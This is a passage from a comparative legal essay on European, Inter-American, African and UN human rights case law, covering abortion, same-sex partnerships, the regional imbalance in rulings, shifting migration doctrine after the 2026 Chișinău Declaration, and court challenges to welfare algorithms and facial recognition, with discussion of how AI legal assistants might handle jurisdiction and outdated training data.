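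Much of the difference between the Irish cases comes from their facts. Neither A nor B was carrying a foetus that was certain to die, so the European Court could have ruled for Mellet without contradicting itself. In 2006 it rejected a complaint similar to Mellet's, *D. v. Ireland*, because the woman had not gone to the Irish courts first.

Deference to states matters in both abortion and same-sex partnership cases. The European Court called the width of the margin of appreciation "crucial" in A, B and C, an abortion case, and in Fedotova it let each state choose the form of same-sex partnership. The Inter-American Court, by contrast, does not accept a lack of consensus as a reason to deny rights to sexual minorities.

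Some disagreement would remain even if the treaties, dates, facts and degree of deference were the same. The Inter-American Court regards a separate institution for same-sex couples as stigmatising in itself, and the European Court has not accepted that. On abortion, the European Court counted women's freedom to travel abroad for the procedure in Ireland's favour, whereas the Committee treated the journey as part of the harm. The Committee's 2018 general comment on the right to life also requires states to provide access to abortion when a woman's health is at risk, which the European Court did not require of Ireland. These bodies disagree about what equality demands and how much protection a foetus should have, and further rulings may not resolve that.

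The four systems also agree on several points. All condemn violence against people because of their sexual orientation. None has ruled that a state breaches its treaty by letting same-sex couples marry or by permitting abortion, and none has recognised a right to abortion on request. Where national law does allow an abortion, the European Court and the Committee both require that women can actually obtain it. The European Court found for C on that basis, and the Committee ruled against Peru in 2005 and Argentina in 2011 for blocking lawful abortions. In Beatriz, the Inter-American Court similarly objected to a system in which nobody could tell a sick woman what her legal position was.

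### Four ways for an AI to respond

An AI system could apply the rulings of the user's region, which are most likely to bind the user's government. But many users have no regional court, and the United States and Canada never joined the American Convention. The user's location may also be irrelevant, as when someone in Madrid asks on behalf of a sister in Manila. It is also awkward to call rights universal while changing them from region to region.

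*The strictest standard* would work reasonably well for partnership. If a multinational company asks an AI agent to draft its policy on benefits for employees' partners, the agent can include same-sex partners everywhere without taking benefits from anyone else. On abortion, however, "strictest" could mean the strongest protection for the woman or for the foetus, so a developer who adopts this rule has to choose between them before applying it.

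*The shared minimum* is the easiest standard to defend to people who disagree, but it covers very little. It would also treat the African system's silence on partnership as a ruling against recognition. A benefits policy written to that minimum could leave out same-sex partners even in countries whose law requires employers to include them.

*Reporting the disagreement* is the best approach for a student or journalist who wants to know what human rights law requires, provided that the assistant gives dates and distinguishes judgments from advice. Otherwise it might present Joslin and Fedotova as equally current. But the agent drafting the benefits policy has to either include same-sex partners or leave them out, and reporting the disagreement doesn't settle which. Its developer or the company still needs a default rule and should be open about having chosen it.

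A survey of rulings is also a poor first answer in an emergency. A pregnant woman in El Salvador whose kidneys are failing needs to know where to get treatment immediately, what her doctors may legally do, and who can help her if they hesitate. The Inter-American Court's judgment might help her lawyer argue for a quick decision, but it does not establish that the hospital may legally end the pregnancy.

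## Where human rights case law comes from

An assistant that applies human rights rulings from the user's region has thousands of judgments for a user in Lyon, a few hundred for a user in Nairobi, and none for a user in Jakarta. Combining the rulings from all regions would not correct this imbalance, because most of them are European.

### Counting the rulings

The European total below is the sum of ten years of figures from the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). The African total comes from the website of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, and the UN total from UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee adopts annual report* (2022). The Inter-American Court numbers its judgments in a single series, and its November 2024 judgment in Beatriz's case is number 549.

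| Body | Rulings | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Court | 10,128 judgments | 2016 to 2025 |
| Inter-American Court | 549 judgments | 1987 to November 2024 |
| African Court | 256 judgments | 2009 to 2024 |
| UN Human Rights Committee | 1,812 Views | 1977 to March 2022 |

Only 135 of the African Court's 256 judgments decided whether a state had violated someone's rights. Most of the others decided whether the Court could hear the case. The European Court delivered 914 judgments in 2025, which is more than 135 every two months.

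The UN total is old, but the Human Rights Committee adds to it slowly. UN Geneva's *Le Comité des droits de l'homme achève les travaux de sa 144e* (2025) reports that the Committee decided 26 complaints on their merits in July 2025, and UN Geneva (2026) reports 34 at its next session in March 2026. All the UN treaty bodies together registered 306 new complaints in 2025 (United Nations, *HRTB Weekly Update*, 2026), while the European Court's judges received 31,800.

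Bajgar and Horenovsky's figure of more than 60,000 judgments by the European Court of Human Rights is hard to reconcile with the Court's own figures. They may have counted complaints instead, which would give a higher number because one judgment often decides several complaints. In 2025, the Court's 914 judgments settled 7,011 complaints.

Raw totals exaggerate Europe's lead in legal ideas. Panels of three judges delivered 622 of the 914 judgments, and these panels mostly apply settled case law to familiar problems such as prison conditions. After one judgment on overcrowded cells, ten more add little to a model's training. The totals also leave out some African law. The court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) had delivered 487 judgments by July 2025, according to The Conclave's *ECOWAS Court highlights judicial outlook, reinforces commitment to regional justice*,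 though not all of them concern human rights.

### Why the totals differ

Age explains some of the gap, since the European Court dates from 1959 and the Inter-American Court from 1979, while the African Court began work only in 2006. But the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights' activity report for 2025 records six new disputes that year, so the court is not catching up. Population does not explain the gap, because the European Court covers about 700 million people, fewer than half as many as live in Africa.

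Access to the courts matters more. Anyone who has failed to get a remedy in the national courts of a European member state can complain directly to the European Court. In the Americas, a person has to petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which decides whether to send the case to the Court. The Commission received 3,357 petitions in 2025 and referred 33 cases.

African governments have restricted access to their court even more. Thirty-four states have accepted the African Court, but individuals and organisations can sue a state directly only if it has also made a declaration under Article 34(6) of the court's protocol. Tardzenyuy (2026) points out in *The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power* that only a small minority of states ever made one. Rwanda withdrew its declaration in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, and Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020. Tunisia's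 withdrawal took effect in March 2026, leaving seven states with declarations in place.

Those five countries were defendants in roughly three-quarters of the disputes that had reached the Court by the end of 2024, and Tanzania alone was the defendant in 44%. New cases fell from 66 in 2019 to 7 in 2022. The pandemic may have contributed, but the numbers have not recovered. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights (2025) has called for the repeal of Article 34(6).

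Allegrozzi reports in *Sahel States' Withdrawal from ECOWAS Undermines Accountability* that citizens of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger lost access to the ECOWAS court when their countries left the bloc in January 2025. All three countries are among the seven that still allow direct access to the African Court.

Money also limits how many cases these bodies can decide. The African Court had a budget of $11.7 million in 2024, and the European Court spends several times as much. The UN's cash shortage has reduced its committees' meeting time. The Human Rights Committee had to move its October 2025 session to March 2026, and the Committee against Torture lost five weeks of meetings in a year, according to UN Geneva's *Le Comité contre la torture achève les travaux de sa 84e session* (2026). ISHR's *At a crossroads* (2026) adds that the UN has never had a suitable formula for funding work on complaints.

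Asia has more than half of the world's people but no regional human rights court. In 2009, Southeast Asian governments set up a human rights commission, which does not rule on individual complaints. The Arab League approved a statute for an Arab human rights court in 2014, but the court has never opened. Türkiye is the main exception in the Middle East because it belongs to the Council of Europe. It accounts for about a third of the European Court's pending complaints.

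### Fewer rulings on health, housing and land

The European Court describes its subject as "civil and political rights". The European Convention and its protocols protect property and education but contain no general right to health care, housing or work. A separate treaty, the European Social Charter, covers those, and a committee, rather than the Court, supervises it.

The UN system has a similar gap. People have been able to complain to the Human Rights Committee since the 1970s, but to the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights only since 2013, and only against the few dozen states that have accepted its complaints procedure. Many of that committee's decisions concern evictions in Spain, so even this small body of law leans towards Europe.

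The African Charter lists the rights to health and education alongside the right to a fair trial, and the African Court can rule on all of them, but many of its judgments concern the criminal trials of Tanzanian prisoners. The court receives so few cases on women's rights that it held a conference about the problem in September 2025.

Collective rights, which belong to a community rather than to its individual members, come up mainly in the African and Inter-American systems. The African Charter expressly gives rights to "peoples", including a right to their natural resources.

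### The Ogiek and the Mau Forest

The Ogiek are an Indigenous people who have traditionally lived by hunting and gathering honey in Kenya's Mau Forest. In 2009 the Kenyan forestry service gave them thirty days to leave, on the grounds that the forest was a protected water catchment. Kenya has never made an Article 34(6) declaration, so the Ogiek could not take Kenya to the African Court themselves. The African Commission did so in 2012, and the case led to Africa's leading judgment on Indigenous land. By the end of 2024 the Commission had brought only three cases to the Court.

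The Court ruled against Kenya on 26 May 2017 and ordered it to give the Ogiek access to their ancestral land, as allAfrica's *African Court Sets Deadline for Kenya to Comply With the Ogiek* recounts. It held that the right to property covers land a community holds in common. It rejected the conservation argument because the evidence pointed to other settlers and government-approved logging as the cause of the damage. It also found that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights to culture, religion and natural resources.

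In 2022 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered Kenya to pay about 158 million shillings, mark out the ancestral land and grant collective title to it, according to the Court's *Order (Compliance) Summary*. The Court later found that Kenya had paid none of the money by December 2025. Claridge (2026), in *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority?*, calls this ruling the Court's first compliance decision. Kenya may not use its domestic law or internal procedures as an excuse for not complying, according to The Star's *Pressure on Kenya as African Court orders immediate implementation of 2017* (2025).

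The European Court has no close counterpart to this judgment. Perhaps the nearest case is a complaint by four Sami villages in Sweden that had lost a long dispute with landowners over winter grazing for their reindeer. In 2010 the Court found only that the proceedings had taken too long. It had already rejected the property claim because the villages had not established a grazing right under Swedish law.

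The treaties' wording explains only part of the difference. The American Convention gives the right to property to "everyone" and does not mention peoples, but since 2001 the Inter-American Court has interpreted it to cover Indigenous communities' common land. The court ruled for the Xákmok Kásek community against Paraguay in 2010 and was still holding hearings on the case fifteen years later (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). An AI system that learned about property only from European judgments could easily miss that a community can own its land without a title deed.

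### How the imbalance could reach an AI's answers

Language models learn from text, and European human rights law provides a lot of it in a convenient form. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, the benchmark on compensation awards, began with 18,367 English judgments from the European Court's free online database.

Other bodies' rulings are harder to collect. The volume of official law reports that the African Court published in 2025 covers decisions from 2021, but AfricanLII's *African Court on Human and Peoples Rights* offers newer judgments free online. The Inter-American Court works mainly in Spanish. Finland's national human rights institution (Finland's NHRI, 2026) writes that it is "almost impossible" to find final decisions on UN complaints in a timely manner.

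Researchers build benchmarks from the data they can get. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* reviews earlier legal benchmarks from Europe, the United States, China and India, but lists none for the African or Inter-American Court. A developer who used these benchmarks to test a model's knowledge of international human rights law would mostly be testing its knowledge of European law.

Most judgments also find a violation. Of the European Court's 914 judgments in 2025, 816 found at least one, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*. The Court rejected or closed more than 31,000 other complaints without a judgment. A model that learned only from judgments would probably greatly overestimate how often complaints succeed.

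Nobody appears to have measured whether language models favour European human rights law. The numbers of rulings and the choice of benchmarks are on record, and it is a plausible inference that they affect a model's answers. The effect could be small, because a large model may well have been trained on every African Court judgment that is online, along with years of commentary on the Ogiek.

Researchers could test this by asking a model about the same eviction in Nairobi, Asunción and Stockholm, and checking which courts' rules it uses. They should also ask without naming a city. If the model can't describe the Ogiek judgment, it needs better data. If it can, but gives the European rule whenever the user leaves out the country, the developer should first try having it prompt the user for their location.

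### Does the imbalance matter?

The UN committees hear complaints from every region, and the Human Rights Committee's recent follow-up work covered the Maldives and Nepal as well as Australia and Finland. But China, India, Indonesia, Japan and Pakistan have not accepted that committee's complaints procedure. The committees' general comments and country reviews reach many more countries. UN Human Rights Analytics' *Every recommendation the UN has ever made on human rights* (2026) collects 267,537 observations on individual countries. But many of these are recommendations that governments made to each other, and a call to "strengthen efforts" on housing does not explain what the right to housing requires.

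National courts better address the shortage of rulings on economic and social rights. In 1985 India's Supreme Court held, in a case about Bombay's pavement dwellers, that the right to life includes a livelihood, though it let the city evict them after giving notice. Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered a broad reform of the health system in 2008 after considering 22 complaints, mostly from patients who could not get treatment. South African judges have ruled on housing, HIV medicine and water. These judgments are often more detailed than anything from a UN committee. But they interpret national constitutions, and many countries have no court with a comparable record.

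The number of rulings also doesn't measure their authority. A Kenyan lawyer would start with the Ogiek judgment because it binds Kenya, while ten thousand European judgments do not. An assistant ought to give binding rulings the same priority, but a model may not, because nothing in ordinary training on text gives a binding judgment more weight than a foreign one that appears a hundred times as often.

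### Weighting and retrieval by region

A developer could train a model more heavily on African and Inter-American judgments. This would help it recall existing rulings, but it would not fill the gaps where courts have never ruled. Training more on the African Court's judgments would also give more weight to Tanzanian criminal trials, which many of those judgments concern.

Retrieval is more promising, because a system that looks up documents needs to find the right judgment only once. It would identify the user's country, check which treaties and courts that country currently accepts, and fetch the relevant rulings. The check has to be up to date, because a Tunisian with a new complaint could take it directly to the African Court in February 2026 but not in April.

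Limiting the search to the user's region would create a different problem, because governments partly control how much case law their region has. When Tanzania closed the Court to new complaints from individuals, it also reduced the number of future rulings an assistant could show Tanzanians.

Suppose a villager in northern Thailand asks whether the government may clear the village to protect a forest. Thailand has no regional court and does not accept complaints to the Human Rights Committee, so an assistant would find no court judgment if it searched by region, but it could find the African Court's Ogiek judgment by searching by subject. The assistant would have to explain that the judgment does not bind Thailand, and look up Thai law as well. But the villager could ask the forestry department the African Court's questions, such as who had damaged the forest and whether anyone had consulted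 the people living in it.

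## Migration and the European Convention: interpretation that changes

An AI system that retrieves a ruling from the right court can still give an outdated answer, because courts sometimes change how they interpret a treaty even though its text stays the same. The European Court of Human Rights does this openly. For decades its changes mostly expanded people's rights, but governments have recently urged it to interpret migrants' rights more narrowly.

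### A birching on the Isle of Man

In 1972 a court on the Isle of Man, a British dependency, sentenced fifteen-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assaulting another pupil. Article 3 of the European Convention prohibits "degrading" punishment. When governments signed the Convention in 1950, many people considered a beating an ordinary punishment for a boy.

In *Tyrer v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court held by six votes to one that a court-ordered birching on the Isle of Man was degrading. It called the Convention "a living instrument" that judges must interpret in light of present-day conditions, and it took account of the penal standards European states had come to share. Many islanders supported birching as a deterrent, but the Court answered that they might think it deterred people because it was degrading.

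The doctrine has also led the Court to reverse itself. Mark Rees, a transgender man, wanted Britain to record him as male on his birth certificate. In 1986 the Court held by twelve votes to three that the right to private life did not require this, because European laws varied widely. It told Britain to keep the matter under review as science and society changed. The Court reached the same result in two similar cases, by ten votes to eight in 1990 and by eleven to nine in 1998.

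In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the complaint of Christine Goodwin, a transgender woman whom British law still treated as a man for purposes such as marriage and her pension. The wording of the right had not changed since Rees lost, but this time all seventeen judges found a violation, pointing to a continuing international trend towards legal recognition.

A model trained only on the outcomes of the three consistent rulings before 2002 would have predicted a fourth. The shrinking majorities were a better guide to the next ruling because they showed that fewer judges supported the court's position.

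### What did states agree to?

The case for evolving interpretation starts with the Convention's general terms, such as "degrading" and "private life". Governments chose these terms instead of listing forbidden practices, so they could expect their application to change. The preamble also lists the "further realisation" of human rights as an aim. Finally, amendments usually need every state's agreement, so if the treaty could be updated only by formal amendment, a single government could block the change.

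The objection to changing interpretation is that a government accepts certain obligations and later finds itself bound by others. Its parliament cannot repeal them by an ordinary vote, and judges choose which trends count. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge who later dissented in Tyrer's case, argued in 1975 that the Convention reached so far into domestic affairs that judges should interpret it cautiously. The Court accepts some limit. In 1986 it refused to find a right to divorce in the Convention because the drafters had deliberately left one out.

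The objection is fairly weak in Tyrer's case, where the Court applied an existing word to a punishment the state itself had inflicted. It is stronger in migration cases. The Convention contains no right to asylum, and Article 3 does not mention deportation. But in 1989 the Court held that Britain could not extradite a man to the United States to face years on death row, because the sending state is responsible for exposing someone to a real risk of inhuman treatment. Much of the Court's later migration law relies on that reasoning.

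### A letter from nine governments

In May 2025 the leaders of Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland published an open letter about the Court's migration rulings. They complained that the Court's interpretation of the Convention had protected the "wrong people" in cases about expelling foreign criminals, The Marietta Times reports. They also argued that the Court had extended the Convention beyond its original intentions, according to Gauci's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*.

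*The Expulsion of Foreign Criminals in Light of European Case Law*, by the ECLJ, a conservative advocacy group, presents the letter as a response to *Sharafane v. Denmark*. In that November 2024 judgment, the Court ruled against Denmark for expelling an Iraqi cocaine trafficker who had no assurance that he could return when his re-entry ban ended.

Other lawyers think the Court already favours governments. An analysis on the blog Strasbourg Observers (2026) argues that in migration cases the Court treats state control as the rule and human rights as the exception. The Court's own figures partly support this. Apart from cases where the authorities had not assessed the risk properly, *The Court's case-law on immigration matters* (2026) reports only one case, from 1997, in which removing a seriously ill person would have breached Article 3. In defence of the governments, the law professor Thym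 points out in *The Chișinău Declaration* (2026) that national courts apply the older, more generous rulings every day, so governments can be affected by them even when the European Court finds few new violations.

### The Chișinău Declaration

All 46 member states of the Council of Europe adopted a declaration on migration in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026. EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation* reproduces its 58 paragraphs.

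The governments affirmed that Article 3's ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute. But they also wrote that the threshold for such treatment must remain "high and constant", "avoiding unnecessary constraints" on expulsion. They added that differences in healthcare should prevent removal only in very exceptional circumstances, and that national courts should be cautious about using rulings on conditions inside Europe to judge conditions elsewhere.

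On Article 8, which protects private and family life, they wrote that a state may expel someone despite the effect on the family if the law allows it and it is necessary for a legitimate aim. They also wrote that national authorities should do most of the balancing, and that the Court should replace their conclusion with its own only if it has strong reasons.

The governments also invoked the living-instrument doctrine, saying that the Convention must remain applicable to "novel challenges". One such challenge was "instrumentalisation", in which a hostile state helps migrants cross a border to pressure its neighbour. Thym calls this use of the doctrine "reversed dynamism", because the governments cite present-day conditions as a reason to limit rights. He thinks it is unusual but legitimate, since interpretation never moved only in migrants' favour.

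The British government told the public that the Declaration was a "more modern interpretation" that would help courts deport serious criminals. Belgium's deputy prime minister called it political guidance that did not interfere with the Court's independence, according to The Brussels Times' *Council of Europe adopts declaration one year after De Wever letter* (2026). Critics saw it as pressure on judges. In *The Chișinău Declaration*, an article for the British legal charity JUSTICE, Needleman (2026) warns that the Declaration could weaken the principle that Convention rights belong equally to everyone. UN experts (2026) fear that such initiatives will normalise violations.

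The Declaration is not binding and does not amend the Convention. The barrister David Blundell argues in Solicitors Journal that it is not even a document that judges would normally use to interpret a treaty, partly because the Court had no role in drafting it. That reason is doubtful, because the rules on interpreting treaties give weight to later agreements among the *parties*. Every party agreed here, unlike in the dispute over the right to strike.

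The Declaration's content is a better reason to doubt its legal effect. Much of it repeats the Court's own phrases, and the governments affirmed that the Court "authoritatively interprets the Convention". Even a judge who treated the Declaration as an agreement would find few new rules in it.

The Court was already deferring to governments on Article 8. In February, in *Case of V.N. and Others v. Sweden* (2026), it found that Sweden had not violated the article by refusing a residence permit to an Azerbaijani man whose wife was dying of cancer there. He had confessed to torture and kidnapping committed while he worked for a security firm in Azerbaijan. In their paper *V.N. and Others v. Sweden*, Schultz and Vedsted-Hansen (2026) object that the Court did not require Sweden to show that he was a current threat. They conclude that the Declaration suggests no substantive change on Article 8.

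### Three rulings on the Belarus border

The Court changed its position on Article 3 six months after the Declaration. From 2021 Belarus had helped people travel to its borders with Poland, Latvia and Lithuania, and those three countries' guards sent many of them straight back. Groups of Afghans, Iraqi Kurds and Cubans complained that the guards had returned them without considering their requests for protection.

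In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights held that a state returning an asylum seeker to a third country without examining the claim must first check whether that country has an adequate asylum procedure. On 24 November 2026 it dropped this requirement for cases where the third country is itself organising the crossings. The Court's *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026) explains that border guards in these cases must now look for two groups of people. The first is people with evident vulnerabilities, such as children or the seriously ill. The second is people with specific grounds for saying that return would evidently expose them to an immediate threat to life or risk of serious ill-treatment, and they normally have to provide some evidence.

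The Court unanimously found that Poland had violated Article 3 by removing one Afghan applicant, because an interim order from the Court was in force that day. It also ruled unanimously for the children in the Latvian case and the relatives accompanying them, but against the other adults. The Cubans lost their claim about removal from Lithuania by eleven votes to six.

Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026) argues that the rulings limit an absolute right to people who can show evident vulnerability or immediate risk. The Court maintains that Article 3 is still absolute. Both are partly right, because a state still may not knowingly send a person to be tortured, but it now has to do less to find out whether that will happen. Thym had predicted in June that the judges would have to redefine what Article 3 requires, since they could not allow exceptions to it.

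It is hard to tell how much the Declaration influenced this. In *On Instrumentalizing Migration*, Heri (2026) thinks the judges clearly meant to accommodate states' concerns, but notes that their definition of instrumentalisation is slightly narrower than the Declaration's. The Court's refers to the actions of a state, while the Declaration's also covers any "other actor". The governments had also made their case well before the Declaration. At hearings in February 2025, Latvia accused the applicants of abusing the system of international protection, according to three human rights lawyers in Border Criminologies' *Legitimising migrant 'instrumentalisation'* (2026).

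The timing still looks bad for the Court's independence. Poland, Latvia and Lithuania signed the 2025 letter while they were defendants in these cases. Three other signatories, Denmark, Estonia and the Czech Republic, intervened to support the defendants' argument about security.

### What an older model would miss

The training data of a language model with a cut-off in early 2025 would include the 2019 rule and probably Sharafane's case. It would not include the letter, the Declaration or the November rulings, and nothing in it would show that the rule had changed. Models trained on older judgments also tend to predict newer ones less accurately.

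A later training cut-off solves only part of the problem. The training data for a model trained in December 2026 might include a few weeks of commentary on the new rule but seven years of judgments, guides and articles that apply the old one. If the model learned mostly from what appears most often, it would still give the old answer.

The system could get the November judgments through retrieval, but it needs to fetch the rulings or the Court's summary, since news coverage could mislead it. Euronews' *Poland, Latvia violated human rights by removing migrants to Belarus* (2026) and Rath's German newspaper report *Urteil zu Pushbacks* (2026) describe the same decisions, but the summary of Rath's report states that, according to the Court, Poland acted correctly.

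The Declaration is a harder test for retrieval. Suppose a user asked in June 2026 whether it had become easier to deport people under the Convention. A search could return three recent and relevant statements. The British government claimed a more modern interpretation, Sichirliiscaia's *Meloni welcomes the Council of Europe’s “Chisinau Declaration” on migration* described the adoption of "a new interpretation" of the Convention, and Needleman stated that the Declaration is not binding. To choose between them, the assistant would need to know that governments can change the Convention by amending it, as they did with Protocol 15, and that otherwise the Court decides what it means. The correct answer in June was that the law had not changed but a major ruling was pending.

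### Freeze, follow or wait

A Lithuanian border agency might ask an assistant whether the agency must check Belarus's asylum procedure before sending someone back there. The assistant's developer could freeze the guidance at a fixed date, update it with each new ruling, or include only settled lines of case law.

| Policy | Advice in late 2024 | Advice in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze at August 2024 | Yes, check it first. | Yes. This no longer matches the Court's rule if Belarus is organising the crossings. |
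| Follow the latest ruling | Yes, check it first. | Not if Belarus is organising the crossings, but look for people in the two protected groups. |
| Follow settled lines only | Yes, check it first. | Never return anyone to a known real risk of ill-treatment. Whether the check is still necessary has no settled answer. |

Freezing the guidance lets everyone inspect it and know it will stay the same. A developer might freeze the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on case-law of the Convention* (2024), whose immigration edition was last updated on 31 August that year. But anyone consulting a guide frozen in 1986 would still read that the Convention did not entitle transgender people to legal recognition. A frozen guide may suit a developer who is choosing values for an AI system, but it is a poor source for a user who needs to know the current law.

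Following the latest ruling works best for that user if the assistant also states how far the ruling reaches. The different outcomes in Sharafane's case in 2024 and V.N.'s in 2026 do not prove that the law changed, because the facts were different. Sharafane faced expulsion with no assured way back, while V.N., who had confessed to torture elsewhere, was refused a permit. Someone who overlooked this difference might conclude that family life no longer protects foreign offenders. The border agency would also need to check EU and refugee law, which may require more than the Convention does.

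The third policy protects against overreacting to one judgment, but it depends on what "settled" means. If a rule counts as settled only after the Court has applied it several times, the assistant would have kept citing Rees after Goodwin won. A new ruling by the Grand Chamber, the Court's most senior panel, should therefore unsettle the old rule at once, even if the developer waits before treating the new one as established. The drawback is that the assistant will sometimes have no answer for a border guard who still has to act.

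### When governments push the guide

If a guide updates automatically from official texts, governments could change an AI system's behaviour by issuing a declaration. A system that treated the Chișinău text as law would have changed its advice in May, six months before any judge had ruled. Accepting changes only from courts would prevent this, but governments can also put pressure on courts. Thym considers it a real risk that some states, including the United Kingdom, will leave the Convention. If judges narrow a right partly to prevent that, a guide that copies their ruling extends the effect of that pressure to every user, without anyone at the developer having to decide whether to accept it.

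Some influence of this kind is proper. The states are parties to the treaty, and they can present arguments to the Court in public for the judges to accept or reject. Campaigners do the same, as when the human rights group Liberty intervened in Goodwin's case with research on other countries' laws. A developer who blocked every change that followed political effort would also have blocked the change made in Goodwin's case.

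A person could review each change before it takes effect and record the old rule, the new one and the Court's reasons. Reviewing only the changes that reduce protection would build in the assumption that rights should only expand, which the governments dispute.

The review should also distinguish between what an assistant tells people about the law and what an AI agent does itself. An assistant that explains the law should report the November rulings as they stand. But the Court allowed, and did not require, states to skip the asylum check in these circumstances, so the developer of an agent that prepares removal papers for the border agency could keep the check as a matter of policy. The border agency might then reasonably ask why its software follows a stricter rule than the Court's, and the developer would have to defend that choice without relying on the Court.

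## Courts on welfare algorithms and facial recognition

Judges also have to reinterpret old texts when technology changes. The human rights treaties of the 1950s and 1960s do not mention software, but governments now use it to look for benefit fraud and to recognise faces in the street, and people have challenged both uses in court. Many of the resulting European judgments rest on the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention. The three-part test applies to this right, and its first part, as worded in Article 8, is that any interference must be "in accordance with the law".

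### SyRI, the Dutch fraud detector

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. Local councils, the tax authority and several other bodies could ask the minister for social affairs to link their records on people's work, fines, taxes, property, housing and other matters. If the analysis suggested an increased risk of fraud, the minister issued a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating. The authorities told people about a report on them only if they asked. Of the 21 projects completed with SyRI or its forerunners between 2008 and 2014, 19 focused on particular neighbourhoods.

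*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (The Hague District Court, 2020) reports that civil society organisations and two writers, joined by a trade union federation, won a case against the state under Article 8. The court considered the legislation's aim of fighting fraud and protecting economic welfare, and held that a state using new technology has a "special responsibility" to balance the benefits against the loss of privacy. It found that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance, in part because the system's use was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

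The court condemned the legislation "in its current form", so the government could have tried again with a more open system. But "transparent and verifiable" could mean publishing the risk indicators, notifying each person who is flagged, or letting an outside auditor inspect the model. These options would require the government to give up very different amounts of secrecy, and an engineer with only the phrase to go on would not know which to build.

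### Reasons for a rejection and bias in a risk profile

Other European courts have been more exact. The *Table of domestic caselaw* (2025), from the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights, summarises nineteen decisions from seven countries. Governments supplied the decisions in reply to a questionnaire, so the sample is not representative.

A Greek civil engineer applied for a state subsidy for young professionals and received an automated rejection from an algorithm that assessed information such as income, profession, age and years of activity. In 2024 Greece's highest administrative court held that the authorities must give detailed reasons for such decisions, including the main stages of the calculation and the facts used in it. An official can check a draft rejection letter against that rule in a few minutes. According to the table, which lists the case under the right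 to a fair trial, the court did not refer to the European Convention, so the rule may come more from Greek administrative law than from human rights texts.

A Dutch case from the same year concerned students who claim to live away from their parents, which entitles them to a larger grant. The student finance agency, DUO, used an automated risk profile to choose whose claims to check. The District Court of Overijssel found indirect discrimination because the seemingly neutral profile had selected students from certain backgrounds disproportionately often, and DUO could not sufficiently justify this. The court told DUO to stop using the profile and refused to admit the evidence it had led to, so bias in choosing whom to investigate could defeat the case even against a student who had lied.

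Two education cases show how much a ruling on surveillance can depend on the available alternatives. In 2020 a court in Marseille cancelled a facial recognition pilot at the entrances of two high schools because the regional government had not shown that badges and ordinary cameras would be inadequate. The same year, a court in Amsterdam let the University of Amsterdam monitor students through their webcams during exams. COVID-19 restrictions had ruled out in-person exams, and the university encrypted the recordings and kept them for only 30 days.

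### Bridges: who and where

Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. Software converts each passing face into numbers and scores how closely they resemble the numbers for each face on the list. If a score passes a set threshold, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to act. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more of the people on the list.

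South Wales Police used facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The system immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed the cameras had scanned his face in a busy shopping street and at a defence exhibition. He lost his case in the High Court in 2019 and appealed.

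The High Court did accept that scanning him interfered with his private life, even though the software held his data only for an instant. The software does more than photograph someone in public, which would not be an interference by itself. It also extracts biometric data, which can identify a person uniquely.

Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) reports that Bridges won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The most important was that the police had not acted "in accordance with the law". Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, calls the case the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology.

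The police had a legal power to use the cameras. But since a 1984 case about telephone tapping, the European Court has interpreted "in accordance with the law" as also requiring rules that protect people against arbitrary decisions. In 2010, for example, it ruled against Britain over a power that let officers stop and search people on a hunch. A police force's published policy can count as such rules, even though it is not an act of parliament.

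The South Wales policies failed because they left individual officers to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. Some watchlist categories were clear, such as people wanted on a warrant, but the police could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The policies contained no criteria for choosing a location. Data protection law required the police to have a proper purpose and to consider the cameras necessary for it, but those requirements did not supply the missing criteria for either decision.

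Bridges's other two successful claims were based on British legislation. The force had assessed the risks to privacy inadequately and had not investigated whether the software might be biased by race or sex.

He lost on proportionality because the Court of Appeal thought that the effect on him was negligible and that the number of other people affected did not give it more weight.

### Why the London policy passed

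On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson, threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, and let him go after checking his identity. Thompson, who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young Londoners away from violence, took the police to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

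The force replaced its policy that September and paid Thompson a settlement, so the court ruled only on the new policy. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* credits the legal action with the change. According to the judgment, the police had decided to review the policy in March 2024, two months before the claim began, so the lawsuit may have shaped the change without causing it.

On 21 April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, two High Court judges ruled for the police. Holgate and Farbey (2026) considered whether the force's facial recognition policy left decisions "dependent on the will of those who apply it", and found that its rules settled the questions South Wales Police had left open.

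| Question | South Wales | London |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why may the police use the cameras? | For any proper law enforcement purpose, if they consider it necessary | To find people at a hotspot for crime or missing persons, to protect an event under threat or critical infrastructure, or to find someone whom specific intelligence places at the location |
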